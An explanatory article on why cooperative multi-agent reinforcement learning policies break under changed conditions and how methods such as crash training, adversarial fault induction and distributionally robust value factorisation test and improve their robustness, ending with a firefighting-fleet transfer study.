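# Why cooperative multi-agent policies fail when the task changes, and how their robustness is tested

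## What an optimal team policy promises, and what can change after training

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn, by trial and error, to carry out a task together. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a simulated vehicle or a video game character. After each step, the environment gives the whole team a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the agents' behaviour to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over one run of the task (an episode), usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Since all agents share the reward, none can gain at another's expense. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists path planning, voltage control and warehouse systems among the applications.

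Teams trained this way can perform very well in their training conditions but poorly when those conditions change slightly. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) trained teams for SMAX, a simulated battle game, with two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. The teams won nearly every match against the opponent from training, but their win rates collapsed when the opponent followed a different strategy, even though the task was still to defeat the other side.

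### The model behind the word "optimal"

Suppose a warehouse runs six robots that fetch shelves and carry them to packing stations. Each robot sees only a few metres around itself, and the team's reward is the number of orders packed. The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts:

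- a set of agents (the six robots);
- a set of states, with a probability distribution b₀ over the state at the start (where robots and stock are when work begins);
- a set of actions for each agent, one choice from each making up a joint action;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and joint action;
- a reward function R, which gives the team one number for each state and joint action;
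- a set of observations for each agent, and a function O that gives their probabilities;
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor (the weight on later rewards).

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has seen and done so far to its next action. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent, and the optimal joint policy is the one with the highest expected return from b₀. Finding it is extremely hard. With two actions, two possible observations and three steps, one robot has 128 possible deterministic policies, and a pair of robots has 16,384 joint policies. With four steps, the pair has more than a billion. So a trained policy usually only approximates the optimum, and some apparent failures of optimal policies may be due to incomplete learning.

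The definition applies only to the given task. Changing T, R, O or b₀ produces a different Dec-POMDP, which may have a different optimal joint policy. Kim and colleagues treat changed conditions as a family of Dec-POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations, where each member has its own transition function, reward function and starting distribution. A joint policy then has a separate expected return in each member, and ranking first in one implies nothing by itself about its rank in another.

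Most cooperative methods follow a scheme called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's actions to judge how good each choice was. Afterwards each robot acts on its own observations alone. This is attractive because the robots need no radio link at run time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CTDE as the dominant cooperative approach and as a design principle that many algorithms share, including MAPPO and QMIX. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) notes that these methods typically assume a fixed set of agents and often struggle when the team, or what its members can observe, changes at deployment.

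One family of methods lets robots choose matching actions without exchanging messages by relying on the individual-global-max condition (IGM), which *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defined. Training estimates a joint value for every combination of actions and a separate value for each agent's own actions. IGM holds if the best joint action is the one that results when each agent picks its own best action. For example, two robots might meet at a crossing too narrow for both, with robot 1 carrying the more urgent load.

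| Joint value | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | 2 | −5 |
| Robot 1 waits | 0 | 1 |

If robot 1's individual values are highest for going and robot 2's are highest for waiting, the pair gets 2, the highest payoff in the table, and IGM holds. Son and colleagues note that two well-known methods impose stricter conditions than IGM needs. VDN requires the joint value to be the sum of the individual values, and QMIX requires that the joint value never fall when an individual value rises. This table satisfies neither requirement, because going is better for robot 1 only when robot 2 waits.

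The robots have learned a convention, "robot 1 goes first", which is fixed in two separate networks. IGM ensures that their choices fit together under the values from training, but it doesn't ensure that those values are still accurate for the crossing.

### Ten points against nine

The following numbers are also invented. Policy A sends all six robots fast down one central aisle and gets a return of 10 in training conditions. Policy B spreads them over three aisles and gets 9. When something blocks the central aisle, the robots under A jam and damage stock, and the return falls to −20, while B still gets 8.

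Let p be the chance that the aisle is blocked in an episode. A's expected return is 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. B's is 9(1 − p) + 8p, or 9 − p. A has the higher expected return only if 10 − 30p > 9 − p, which means p < 1/29, about 3.4%. If the aisle is blocked in one episode out of ten, A averages 7 and B averages 8.9.

Training that never includes a blocked aisle in effect sets p to zero, so it always selects A. More training only makes the estimate of A's 10 more precise. A simulator that blocks the aisle in 2% of episodes still favours A, whatever the true figure in the warehouse. The threshold is A's advantage while nothing changes (1) divided by the sum of that advantage and A's disadvantage after the change (28), or about 3.4%. Below that threshold, training selects A for an advantage of 1, even though A does worse by 28 once the aisle is blocked.

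Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a single-agent example in which the ranking of two policies reverses after training, even though nothing in the environment fails. A robot zookeeper must find the otters. It can read a map at the entrance or peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so map-reading is optimal in all of them. In new zoos it will misread some maps. If it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, peeking would have been the better policy, even though it was second best in every training zoo.

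### From optimisation to brittleness

A policy is brittle if it performs worse under conditions that were absent from training. The argument that optimisation tends to make policies brittle has three premises, some better supported by evidence than others.

*Training rewards reliance on whatever stayed constant.* If the packing station never moves, a robot that has memorised the route scores as well as one that looks for the station, and may score better because it spends no time looking. *SMACv2 (2022)* tested this kind of reliance on SMAC, a set of battle scenarios from the game StarCraft II, by training teams whose members received only their own identity number and the time step, with no information about allies or enemies. These teams did as well as teams with normal observations on easy scenarios and still won often on several hard ones. SMAC's scenarios have so little randomness that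 a policy only has to be right along a single course of events. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Abel and Storkey, 2026) found that policies without memory matched policies with memory in over half of the benchmark scenarios tested, and *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports similar results for other benchmarks.

These results show that shortcuts are sufficient on the benchmarks, but not that an ordinary policy with full observations uses them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point. In its foraging task, two agents earn a reward only when both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with the goals in fixed places did well with that layout but failed when the goals moved, even though the rest of the task was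 unchanged.

A similar effect appears in models without learning. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied an idealised forest in which a planner arranges trees and firebreaks to keep as much timber as possible after a random spark. The optimal layout has many firebreaks where sparks are likely and few where they are rare. It yields a lot of timber but is very sensitive to sparks that start landing elsewhere.

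A reinforcement learner learns from the results of its own actions, so training gives it no direct feedback on states it never reaches. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured the effect of this on single agents that control simulated walking bodies. They trained ten agents per algorithm, took states from the middle of one agent's successful runs, and made another agent continue from there. With a humanoid body and the PPO algorithm, agents failed in 3.9% of ordinary runs, but from 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had reached. Recovery from these states was possible, because the agents that first reached them had continued successfully. Each agent had its own way of holding the upper body, and the states visited by different agents hardly overlapped.

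The result also depends on the task. In the same experiment, PPO agents controlling a four-legged body failed from only about 3.5% of other PPO agents' states, since unfamiliar states matter less when the body is hard to tip over.

*Each agent's best action depends on what its teammates do.* At the crossing, "go" is worth 2 to the team if robot 2 waits and −5 if it doesn't. Training the robots together settles on one such pairing of actions, and the team's score doesn't penalise a pairing that works only among these particular robots. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) measured the effect in Overcooked, a cooking game that requires close cooperation in a small kitchen. MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with their original team and 3.0 with ten new partners. Agents trained with another learning rule scored 2.8 with their own team and 10.0 with new partners, so the ranking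 reversed, much as it did for policies A and B.

This premise is the least general of the three. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents from five independent training runs and found that they did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) likewise found, in an environment with drones and observers, that agents had learned to coordinate in general, not just with their training partners. One plausible reason is that drivers on a road have fewer arbitrary choices to make than cooks in a cramped kitchen. When the task determines who goes first, agents develop few conventions that a new partner wouldn't know.

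### Why the conclusion is not a necessity

If all three premises hold, optimisation does nothing to prevent a collapse under conditions it never included. A collapse is still not inevitable, because the change may not affect the policy's assumptions, or may be mild enough that the old policy is still nearly the best available.

More importantly, designers choose the training conditions. A policy that is optimal across a wide range of missions may hold up across that range. In the invented example, training selects B if the simulator blocks the aisle in more than 1 episode in 29. In the general version from Ghosh and colleagues, the designer treats the environment's identity as hidden and looks for the policy with the highest expected return over all the environments that remain possible given the training evidence. That policy may not be optimal in any single environment, as with peeking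 through windows. The guarantee covers the expected return and holds only if the assumed range of environments is right.

Several experiments support training on varied conditions. Agents that Zhang and colleagues trained on many goal positions coped with positions they had never seen. In *Brittle by Design?* (2026), a study of a firefighting fleet, a coordinator trained on several scenarios had the highest average score in every scenario, including one absent from its training. But the conditions have to vary in relevant ways. The agents trained on many goal positions still formed conventions, and they performed worse with new partners. Kim and colleagues found that teams trained on several regimes (combinations of opponent strategy and starting conditions) won about 60% of matches in those regimes but only about 20% in unseen ones. Adding a component that inferred the current regime from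 recent events narrowed the gap only slightly.

A theoretical result helps explain why modest variety may not be enough. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy it is compared with under the same conditions; after the blockage, A's regret relative to B is 28. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent whose regret stays within a bound over a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its task, meaning a model of what causes what. A team that only has to handle three warehouses can rely on memorised regularities, but one that must handle a very wide range of changes needs something closer to knowledge of how warehouses work.

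### What can change

Conditions can change in several ways after training. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies them by which of the mechanisms that generate a single step of interaction is affected. It covers the starting state, the dynamics, the reward, the observations and the policy's implementation. The implementation changes, for example, when engineers compress a trained network and the smaller version chooses different actions. In a team, the membership can also change.

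| What changes | Part of the Dec-POMDP | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | b₀ | Work begins with the popular stock in other aisles |
| Dynamics | T | A new floor coating doubles the braking distance |
| Reward or goal | R | Urgent medical orders now outrank volume |
| Observations | O | Dust on the lenses hides small obstacles |
| Team membership | the set of agents | One robot breaks down, or another maker's robot joins |

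Any difference of this sort between training and later use is a distribution shift. It is a mission shift if it changes the team's goal or the scenario in which the team must achieve it. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) puts changes of mission in their own category, apart from changes in the environment or in the robot's hardware. Adding or removing a robot changes the set of joint actions, so it falls outside the family of Dec-POMDPs that Kim and colleagues use. A single robot cannot distinguish a change in a teammate's behavior from a change in the dynamics.

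A claim that a team is "robust" therefore means little unless it specifies the change. Wibowo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms on simple grid tasks and found that their ranking depended on which component changed, and that none was best in every case.

The effect of a change also depends on when it happens. A change between episodes lets the team start fresh under the new conditions, as when the robots arrive in the morning after the racks have been moved. A change during an episode finds the robots in a situation they reached under the old plan, with shelves already lifted and some robots deep in what is now a dead end. A forklift that follows its usual route changes the state every second, but this is not a shift, because the rules stay the same. If the forklift starts turning at random, the dynamics have changed.

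Agents are often told about a new goal but not about a worn tyre, and some changes are hard to detect even in principle. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7. Later it starts on the right with probability 0.7, but its camera now produces a mirror image. In both cases it sees "left" 70% of the time, and it can't tell that anything is different until it moves. An agent's own estimates can sometimes help predict failure. Lan and colleagues found that humanoid agents trained with another algorithm, SAC, assigned much lower expected returns to the unfamiliar states from which they later fell than to those from which they recovered, though the two ranges overlapped.

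In a team, it can be worse for one agent to notice a change than for none to, a problem that a lone agent never has. In the crossing example, suppose the urgent load is now on robot 2, so the values 2 and 1 trade places. If both robots notice, robot 2 goes first and the pair earns 2. If neither notices, robot 1 still goes first and they earn 1. If only robot 2 notices, both go and they earn −5. If only robot 1 notices, both wait and earn nothing. This risk is the basic argument for explicit coordination, meaning messages or assignments that agents exchange while they act.

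### Holding up, recovering, and failing badly

Robustness is how well a team keeps performing while a disturbance or changed condition lasts, and resilience is its ability to recover after a disturbance. Suppose the warehouse packs 100 orders an hour and a robot fails. If output drops to 90 and stays there, the team is fairly robust but has not recovered. If output drops to 20 and returns to 100 within the hour, the team is resilient but not robust. *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which defines robustness as continuing to function in the face of perturbations, observes that the two support each other, since a system must survive long enough to adapt.

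An average can also hide catastrophic failures, which are outcomes past a limit stated beforehand. Lan and colleagues counted a fall that ended the simulation as catastrophic, and suggested an extremely low return as an alternative criterion. Suppose the limit in the warehouse is a return of −10. With a 3% chance of a blocked aisle, policy A still has the higher average return, 9.10 against 8.97 for B. Someone who compares only the averages will choose A, even though it crosses the limit in 3% of episodes and B never does.

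Guarding against such outcomes can reduce average performance only slightly. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) made the planner in the forest model averse to large losses. The average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion, while very large fires became much rarer and losing the entire forest became impossible. They warned that the reduction could be larger in other models. They also conjectured, but did not test, that the risk-averse design would lose less if sparks began to fall in new places.

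## A teammate that stops working, and training for the worst case

One of the simplest changes a team can face is the loss of a member. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) believed they were the first to study unexpected crashes in multi-agent systems. Their paper, *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, begins with a small example. Two agents on a 10 × 10 grid have 20 steps to touch two buttons. The team normally loses a point each step and gains 5 for touching a button, so it scores higher by finishing sooner. The agents and buttons start in the same places every time, and each agent observes only its own position.

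After two million steps of training with QMIX, each agent took the shortest path to the button near it, and the pair completed the task. The researchers then froze one agent for a whole episode. The other agent touched its own button as usual, then wandered until time ran out without trying the second button.

Splitting the work is the efficient solution, but it left the survivor with no useful behaviour once its own half was done. In a normal episode, the partner soon touches the other button and the game ends, so what an agent does after touching its own button hardly matters. The survivor also could not detect the crash, because it saw only its own position.

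In this task, the agents could have been robust without giving up any return in normal conditions. Suppose each agent touches its own button and then walks to the other one. If its partner works, the episode ends at the same moment as before, with the same return. If its partner has crashed, the agent finishes the task alone. In the warehouse example, by contrast, policy B gave up a point in normal conditions to be safe when the aisle was blocked. Because the safe policy and the wandering policy tie in normal conditions here, the training reward doesn't distinguish between them.

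Zhao and colleagues broke the tie by crashing agents during training. At the start of each episode every agent crashes with probability α, and a "coach" then adjusts α according to how well the team did:

α ← α + 0.01 × (I − α)

Here I is 1 if performance reached a threshold and 0 if it didn't, so crashes become more common as the team learns to cope with them. After this training the survivor touched both buttons. Since its observations are the same whether or not the partner works, it must have learned a rule that suits both cases.

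The StarCraft results are harder to interpret. In these battles, a crashed agent acts at random instead of standing still. The table gives win rates in per cent when each agent has a 1% or 10% chance of crashing.

| Map | QMIX, 1% | With coach, 1% | QMIX, 10% | With coach, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 67.0 | 88.6 | 56.9 | 79.2 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s5z | 85.3 | 88.0 | 43.6 | 51.7 |
| 8m_vs_5z | 94.1 | 94.2 | 71.6 | 81.1 |
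| 8s_vs_3s5z | 88.6 | 93.9 | 68.6 | 71.3 |

On 8m_vs_5z, the coach makes no difference when crashes are rare and adds 9.5 points when they are common, as expected if it protects against crashes. On 3s_vs_5z, where three long-range units face five short-range ones, it adds about 22 points at both crash rates. With three agents and a 1% crash rate, 97% of episodes have no crash, so most of the gain at that rate must come from better play when no agent crashes.

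On 8s_vs_3s5z, QMIX had learned only to attack continuously, which wins as long as enough units are working. Zhao and colleagues observe that once the algorithm has found a simple winning strategy, it has little incentive to look for another. Crashes during training can supply that incentive, but their frequency matters. On 8m_vs_5z, training at a constant 1% crash rate lowered the win rate from 94.1% to 86.9% when tested at that same crash rate.

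### Choosing which failures to train on

Random crashes often happen when they do little harm. In adversarial training, a second learner, rewarded when the team loses, chooses the failures instead. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains StarCraft teams against a population of such attackers, a method called ROMANCE. An attacker picks a moment and an agent, and forces that agent to take the action with the lowest value by the agent's own estimates. Each attacker has a fixed budget per episode (eight attacks on the map 2s3z), because unlimited attacks could destroy the team. The team and the attackers take turns training. The method also keeps an archive of attackers that behave differently from one another, so that the team doesn't learn to beat only one style of attack.

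On 2s3z, ordinary QMIX won 92.8% of undisturbed battles but only 26.7% of battles against strong attackers. ROMANCE won 97.9% of undisturbed battles and 81.6% of attacked ones. A team trained against a single attacker won 56.1% of attacked battles. On some maps, this kind of training also worsened results in undisturbed battles. On 3s_vs_3z, the team trained this way won 80.6% of them, compared with 98.3% for QMIX, though its results varied widely between runs. None of the teams had faced the test attackers before, but those attackers came from further runs of ROMANCE's own method, so the ROMANCE team was already familiar with attackers of that kind.

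An attacker that is active at every step can also make a team so cautious that it stops cooperating. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026) address this in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* by attaching a penalty to each induced failure. Their method, MARTA, adds two learners to training. At each step, a "switcher" decides whether an agent should malfunction, and which one. An "adversary" then makes the faulty agent act either randomly or in the way that does the most damage, while the other agents follow their own policies and learn to respond.

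The switcher's reward at each step is −R when it does nothing and −(R + c) when it causes a fault, where R is the team's reward and c is the penalty for causing a fault. The switcher therefore gains from a fault only where the expected damage exceeds c. As c approaches zero, it can gain by causing faults at every step, which makes the team over-cautious again. In Traffic Junction, where simulated cars must cross intersections without colliding, the switcher learned to concentrate its faults at the intersections and at the entry and exit points.

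Mguni and colleagues tested teams under injected faults, with and without MARTA. Adding MARTA to QMIX raised the final return by 11.1% in Traffic Junction, 21.4% in a pursuit game and 44.6% in a foraging task. In StarCraft, the gain was 114.9% for a team of three and 9.3% for a team of eight, with the same fault probability of 0.2 per step. This makes sense because a large team has spare members and loses less when one fails. The largest gain, 116.7%, came from adding MARTA to VDN with three agents, where the mean return rose from 2.57 to 5.57. That figure is rough because it rests on three training runs and the baseline's standard deviation (3.14) was larger than its mean.

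The timing of the faults seems to matter, since the team did much worse in the pursuit game when the researchers replaced the learned switcher with one that caused faults at random. MARTA did about as well as EIR, a method in which agents infer which teammates are unreliable, when the same agent failed in both training and testing. When any agent could fail at any step during the test, MARTA did better in all four environments. Mguni and colleagues also prove that the contest between team and switcher has a unique solution and that learning converges to it. However, the proof covers lookup tables and linear models, and the experiments used neural networks.

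### Varying the team instead of breaking it

Some teams don't need to train with failures. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) trained simulated drones to collect data from ground sensors. A drone collects from any sensor within 20 metres, and the mission succeeds if the team reaches every sensor within 500 seconds. Each training episode began with one to eight drones and one to 36 sensors. All drones share one policy, built to accept any number of teammates and sensors.

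The researchers trained one policy without failures and two with failures, using a probability of 0.0005 for one and 0.002 for the other that each drone would drop out permanently at any step. They then tested each policy at all three failure rates, including zero. The policy trained without failures succeeded in 99.6% of missions when no drones could fail and 99.7% at the highest failure rate, and its average completion time stayed at about 31 seconds. The policies trained with failures were no better. One of them took 36 to 37 seconds, but that difference may be due to chance because there was only one training run per condition.

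A further comparison shows that varying the team size in training made the policy robust to failures. A policy trained only with teams of five, also without failures, did worse as the failure probability rose. The policy trained on varied team sizes kept a high success rate even at a failure probability of 1, when all drones but one drop out after the first step.

Each drone chooses its action from the positions of the nearest uncollected sensors and the nearest active teammates. When a team of five loses two members, the survivors observe what a team of three would observe partway through an ordinary mission, which is a common situation in their training. Training small teams more often helped. A team of n drones produces n agents' worth of experience per step, so drawing team sizes uniformly gives small teams too small a share of the experience. Drawing them with probability proportional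 to 1/n raised the success rate of lone drones by 9.7 percentage points.

This depends on the survivors knowing about the loss. A failed drone disappears from its teammates' observations at once, and the team always knows which sensors remain. The agents in the button task did not know whether their partner was still doing its half of the work or what remained of that half. Lamenza and colleagues list restricted communication and partial failures as future work. A drone that still reports its position but has stopped collecting data would probably be a much harder test, because the survivors would keep treating it as a working teammate.

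### The worst case over a set of environments

The same approach can cover changes in the surroundings. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the dynamics of the training environment, called the nominal model P⁰, which give the probabilities of what the agents will observe next for every history and joint action. The designer defines an uncertainty set around this model, a collection of other environments that the team might meet. The radius ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of this set.

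In one version, every environment in the set has the form (1 − ρ)P⁰ + ρν, where ν can be any distribution. With ρ = 0.05, events follow the training model 95% of the time, and anything may happen in the other 5%. Another version includes every environment within total variation distance ρ of P⁰, which means that the probability of any event differs from its probability under P⁰ by at most ρ.

The robust value of a joint action is its value in the worst environment in the set. Ordinary training estimates a value as the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best continuation, where γ is the discount factor. For the (1 − ρ)P⁰ + ρν version, the robust estimate is

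reward + γ(1 − ρ) × expected value of the best continuation under P⁰.

The factor 1 − ρ comes from assuming that the environment has a "fail state" with zero value. The worst possible ν always leads there, so the share ρ of the future contributes nothing.

Agents acting separately must still choose a joint action that is good in the worst case. Qu and colleagues show that giving each agent its own worst case doesn't work, using an example with two agents, two actions each and two possible environments. The table gives the team's value for each pair of actions.

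| Agent 1, agent 2 | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A cautious team should choose matching actions, which guarantee 0.7. Agent 1's individual values for its two actions are 0 and 0.3 in environment 1, and 0.2 and 0.1 in environment 2. If it takes the lower value for each action, it gets 0 and 0.1 and chooses action 2. In the same way, agent 2 gets 0.5 and 0.4 and chooses action 1. Together, these actions guarantee only 0.6. Each agent compares values from two different environments, although the team will be in only one of them.

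The solution is to find the worst case once, for the whole team, and derive every agent's values from that shared model. Qu and colleagues call the resulting condition distributionally robust IGM. It requires that when each agent picks its own best action, the joint action has the best worst-case value. They prove that values derived from the shared model meet this condition if suitable individual values exist for every environment in the set. In practice, a VDN, QMIX or QTRAN network combines the individual values into a team value as usual, and training moves that team value towards the robust estimate. The agents don't need to exchange messages at run time.

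The example also shows that preparing for the worst case can require more coordination than the original task. Whatever agent 2 does, agent 1 should choose action 2 in environment 1 and action 1 in environment 2. Its best action depends on agent 2's only in the worst-case column. VDN and QMIX can't represent that dependence exactly, for the same reason they couldn't represent the warehouse crossing, so the version of the proof for VDN and QMIX doesn't cover a case like this.

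Qu and colleagues tested the method on heating and cooling control in simulated buildings, training in one setting and testing in others. When both climate and season changed, the total variation version raised the normalised return from 0.440 to 0.627 with VDN and from 0.654 to 0.733 with QTRAN. The rise with QMIX, from 0.478 to 0.520, was within the margin of error. The researchers chose ρ by checking results in two of the changed climates, so they had some information about the kind of change to expect.

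In several cases, robust training also improved results in the training conditions, including for the coach on 3s_vs_5z and ROMANCE on 2s3z. Qu and colleagues suggest that it reduces errors caused by partial observation and separate decision-making. But robust training can also make these results worse. On the map 8m, ROMANCE won 94.3% of undisturbed battles, while plain QMIX won 98.2%.

The StarCraft test used 3s_vs_5z again. After training, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to each agent's reading of every enemy's normalised position. With small values of ρ, the robust versions of VDN and QMIX won significantly more often than the ordinary ones. The gain grew with ρ up to a point and then shrank. Qu and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to excessive caution.

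More specifically, the formula suggests that a large ρ makes a team short-sighted. This test used the (1 − ρ)P⁰ + ρν version, whose update is identical to ordinary training with the discount factor lowered from γ to γ(1 − ρ). If γ is 0.99, a team takes roughly the next 100 steps into account. With ρ = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891 and the team looks only about nine steps ahead. Ordinary training with a somewhat lower discount factor should therefore produce the same gain, so the test is weak evidence that preparing for different environments helped.

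### Changes outside the set

Qu and colleagues prove that the true value of a joint action is at least its robust value if the real environment belongs to the uncertainty set, but the theorem guarantees nothing if the environment lies outside it. The main objection to training for the worst case is therefore that it protects only against changes the designer thought of. A designer who never imagines a blocked aisle will leave it out of the set, just as it was left out of the warehouse simulator. Enlarging the set to be safe lowers the guaranteed value and, as the StarCraft test showed, can eventually make the team perform worse.

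One reply is that protection often extends somewhat beyond the set. In the StarCraft test, the robust teams still did better even though the noise was almost certainly outside the set for any small ρ. In an environment of the form (1 − ρ)P⁰ + ρν, anything that was certain in training must still happen with probability at least 1 − ρ, whereas noise of that size alters practically every reading at every step. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teams trained against an attack that suppresses coordination between groups of agents, then fought with one member disabled. On one map, the weakened units fell back while a healthier one held the line, and the team won by concentrating its fire. On another, the team won without its only healer. These are descriptions of individual battles, so they don't show how often such recoveries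 happen.

The protection also weakens as test conditions move further from those in training. Yuan and colleagues trained ROMANCE for eight attacks per episode on 2s3z, then tested it with more attacks of the same type. Its win rate fell from 81.6% at eight attacks to 66.7% at ten and 41.5% at fourteen, though ordinary QMIX won only 2.8% at fourteen. Mguni and colleagues likewise report that MARTA did worse when the pattern of faults in the test differed from the one in training. In a study of 82,620 experiments, robustness to one type of disturbance did not reliably carry over to another.

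How far a changed task is from training depends on what the agents observe, so counting the changes can be misleading. The drone policy trained with at most eight drones also worked with 20, and average completion times generally kept falling as the team grew. Each drone observes only its seven nearest teammates, so its observations in a team of 20 are much the same as in a team of eight. Lamenza and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in tasks where a larger team changes what each agent sees.

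A more radical reply is to do without a list of threats. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, point out that any combination of agents might fail, so a team of ten has 1,024 combinations of working and faulty members, too many to train on thoroughly. Their method, MIR3, trains with no failures or attackers. It subtracts a penalty from the reward:

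reward − λ × I(history; action)

I is the mutual information, a measure of how much an agent's history reveals about its next action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An agent that reacts to every move its teammates make receives a high penalty, so training favours actions that are useful whatever the others do.

Li and colleagues then trained a worst-case attacker against each finished team. Across six StarCraft tasks, MIR3 performed better against these attackers than methods that had trained with attackers. It also did better under ordinary disturbances, such as noisy observations, repeated actions and stronger opponents. They also tested it on ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place while one of them worked against the rest. Its average reward over ten runs was 14.29% higher than that of the best competing method. Their proof relies on an assumption about how evenly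 the team's experience covers possible situations. They accept that this assumption may not hold in practice, but the experiments don't depend on it.

When Li and colleagues set the penalty weight λ above 0.0005 on one StarCraft map, both ordinary and robust performance collapsed because the agents could no longer use what they had seen. A team that must discover for itself that conditions have changed needs to react to its recent history, which MIR3 discourages. MIR3 is probably better suited to disturbances that a team can ignore, such as a teammate behaving erratically, than to changes that require a new plan.

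All of these methods also keep the goal fixed. The robust update of Qu and colleagues varies the dynamics over the set but not the reward, and a crash or an attack doesn't change what the team is supposed to achieve. A team can therefore withstand every failure it trained for and still pursue its old goal after someone gives it a new one.

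## A firefighting fleet trained on one fire and sent to another

Moving a team to a new place is a milder change than giving it a new goal, but it can still wipe out everything the team gained from training. *Brittle by Design?*, a Virginia Tech study from October 2026, tested this with a simulated fleet of ten firefighting aircraft and a coordinator that gives them orders. The researchers trained one coordinator on fires around Palisades, a town on the Californian coast, and another on fires around a small town in the Pyrenees. They then tested each coordinator in the other place, with the same aircraft, tactics and task of limiting the damage.

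### The fleet, its orders and its score

The simulator comes from the German Aerospace Center, where Cigal, Naeem and colleagues used it to compare firefighting tactics in *Sensitivity analysis of aerial wildfire fighting tactics with heterogeneous fleets* (2025). Each scenario is a 10 × 10 km map divided into cells of vegetation, town, water and bare ground. The fire starts at a random point within a 4 km² zone and spreads between cells at a rate that depends on fuel, terrain and weather. The fleet takes off an hour after ignition in the Palisades scenario and half an hour after ignition in the Pyrenees scenario.

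Five of the aircraft are seaplanes, which carry 1,300 kg and can fly for seven hours, but need a long stretch of open water to refill. The other five are electric aircraft that take off vertically. They carry only 360 kg and fly for 27 minutes on a charge, but they can refill from ponds close to the fire.

The coordinator is a single neural network. Every ten minutes, it assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics. Sixteen of them combine three choices:

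- what to protect: the town, water sources, highly flammable vegetation, or slopes where the fire could run uphill;
- whether to chase the fastest-spreading flames around the chosen point, or stay with that point until the fire there is over;
- whether to drop water on the flames or along the edge of the fire.

The remaining tactic is to help build a line around the whole fire. With ten aircraft, there are 17¹⁰ possible sets of orders, or about two trillion. Each aircraft picks its own target within its tactic, using fixed priorities that differ between the two aircraft types.

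The score for each fire is

1 − ¼ (A + C + E + D) − X

A is the burnt area, C the cost, E the emissions and D the deaths, each as a share of the maximum possible for the region. X is 1 if the fire spreads beyond the map and 0 if it doesn't. An escape lowers the score by a full point, so contained fires score close to 1 and escaped fires score below zero. The mean score therefore depends mainly on how many fires the fleet contains.

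The researchers trained each coordinator on 150,000 simulated fires with the PPO algorithm, using the change in the score as the reward at each step. They then froze it and tested it on 1,000 fires in each place, with the same ignition points and weather for every policy. They compared it with random orders and with a fixed rule that the electric aircraft always protect water sources and the seaplanes always protect the town.

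### The coordinators change places

| Policy | Palisades: fires contained | Palisades: mean score | Pyrenees: fires contained | Pyrenees: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades coordinator | 98.1% | 0.972 | 6.2% | −0.113 |
| Pyrenees coordinator | 95.5% | 0.943 | 15.5% | 0.017 |
| Fixed rule | 87.4% | 0.853 | 7.5% | −0.088 |
| Random orders | 87.9% | 0.860 | 5.5% | −0.122 |

Most of the fall from 98.1% to 6.2% reflects the difficulty of the Pyrenees, where the fleet is too small for most fires. Comparing policies on the same fires is fairer. Of 1,000 fires in the Pyrenees, the Palisades coordinator contained 62, random orders 55, the fixed rule 75 and the Pyrenees coordinator 155. The Palisades coordinator's mean score was not significantly better than that of random orders (p = 0.46), and it was significantly worse than that of the fixed rule (p = 0.0072).

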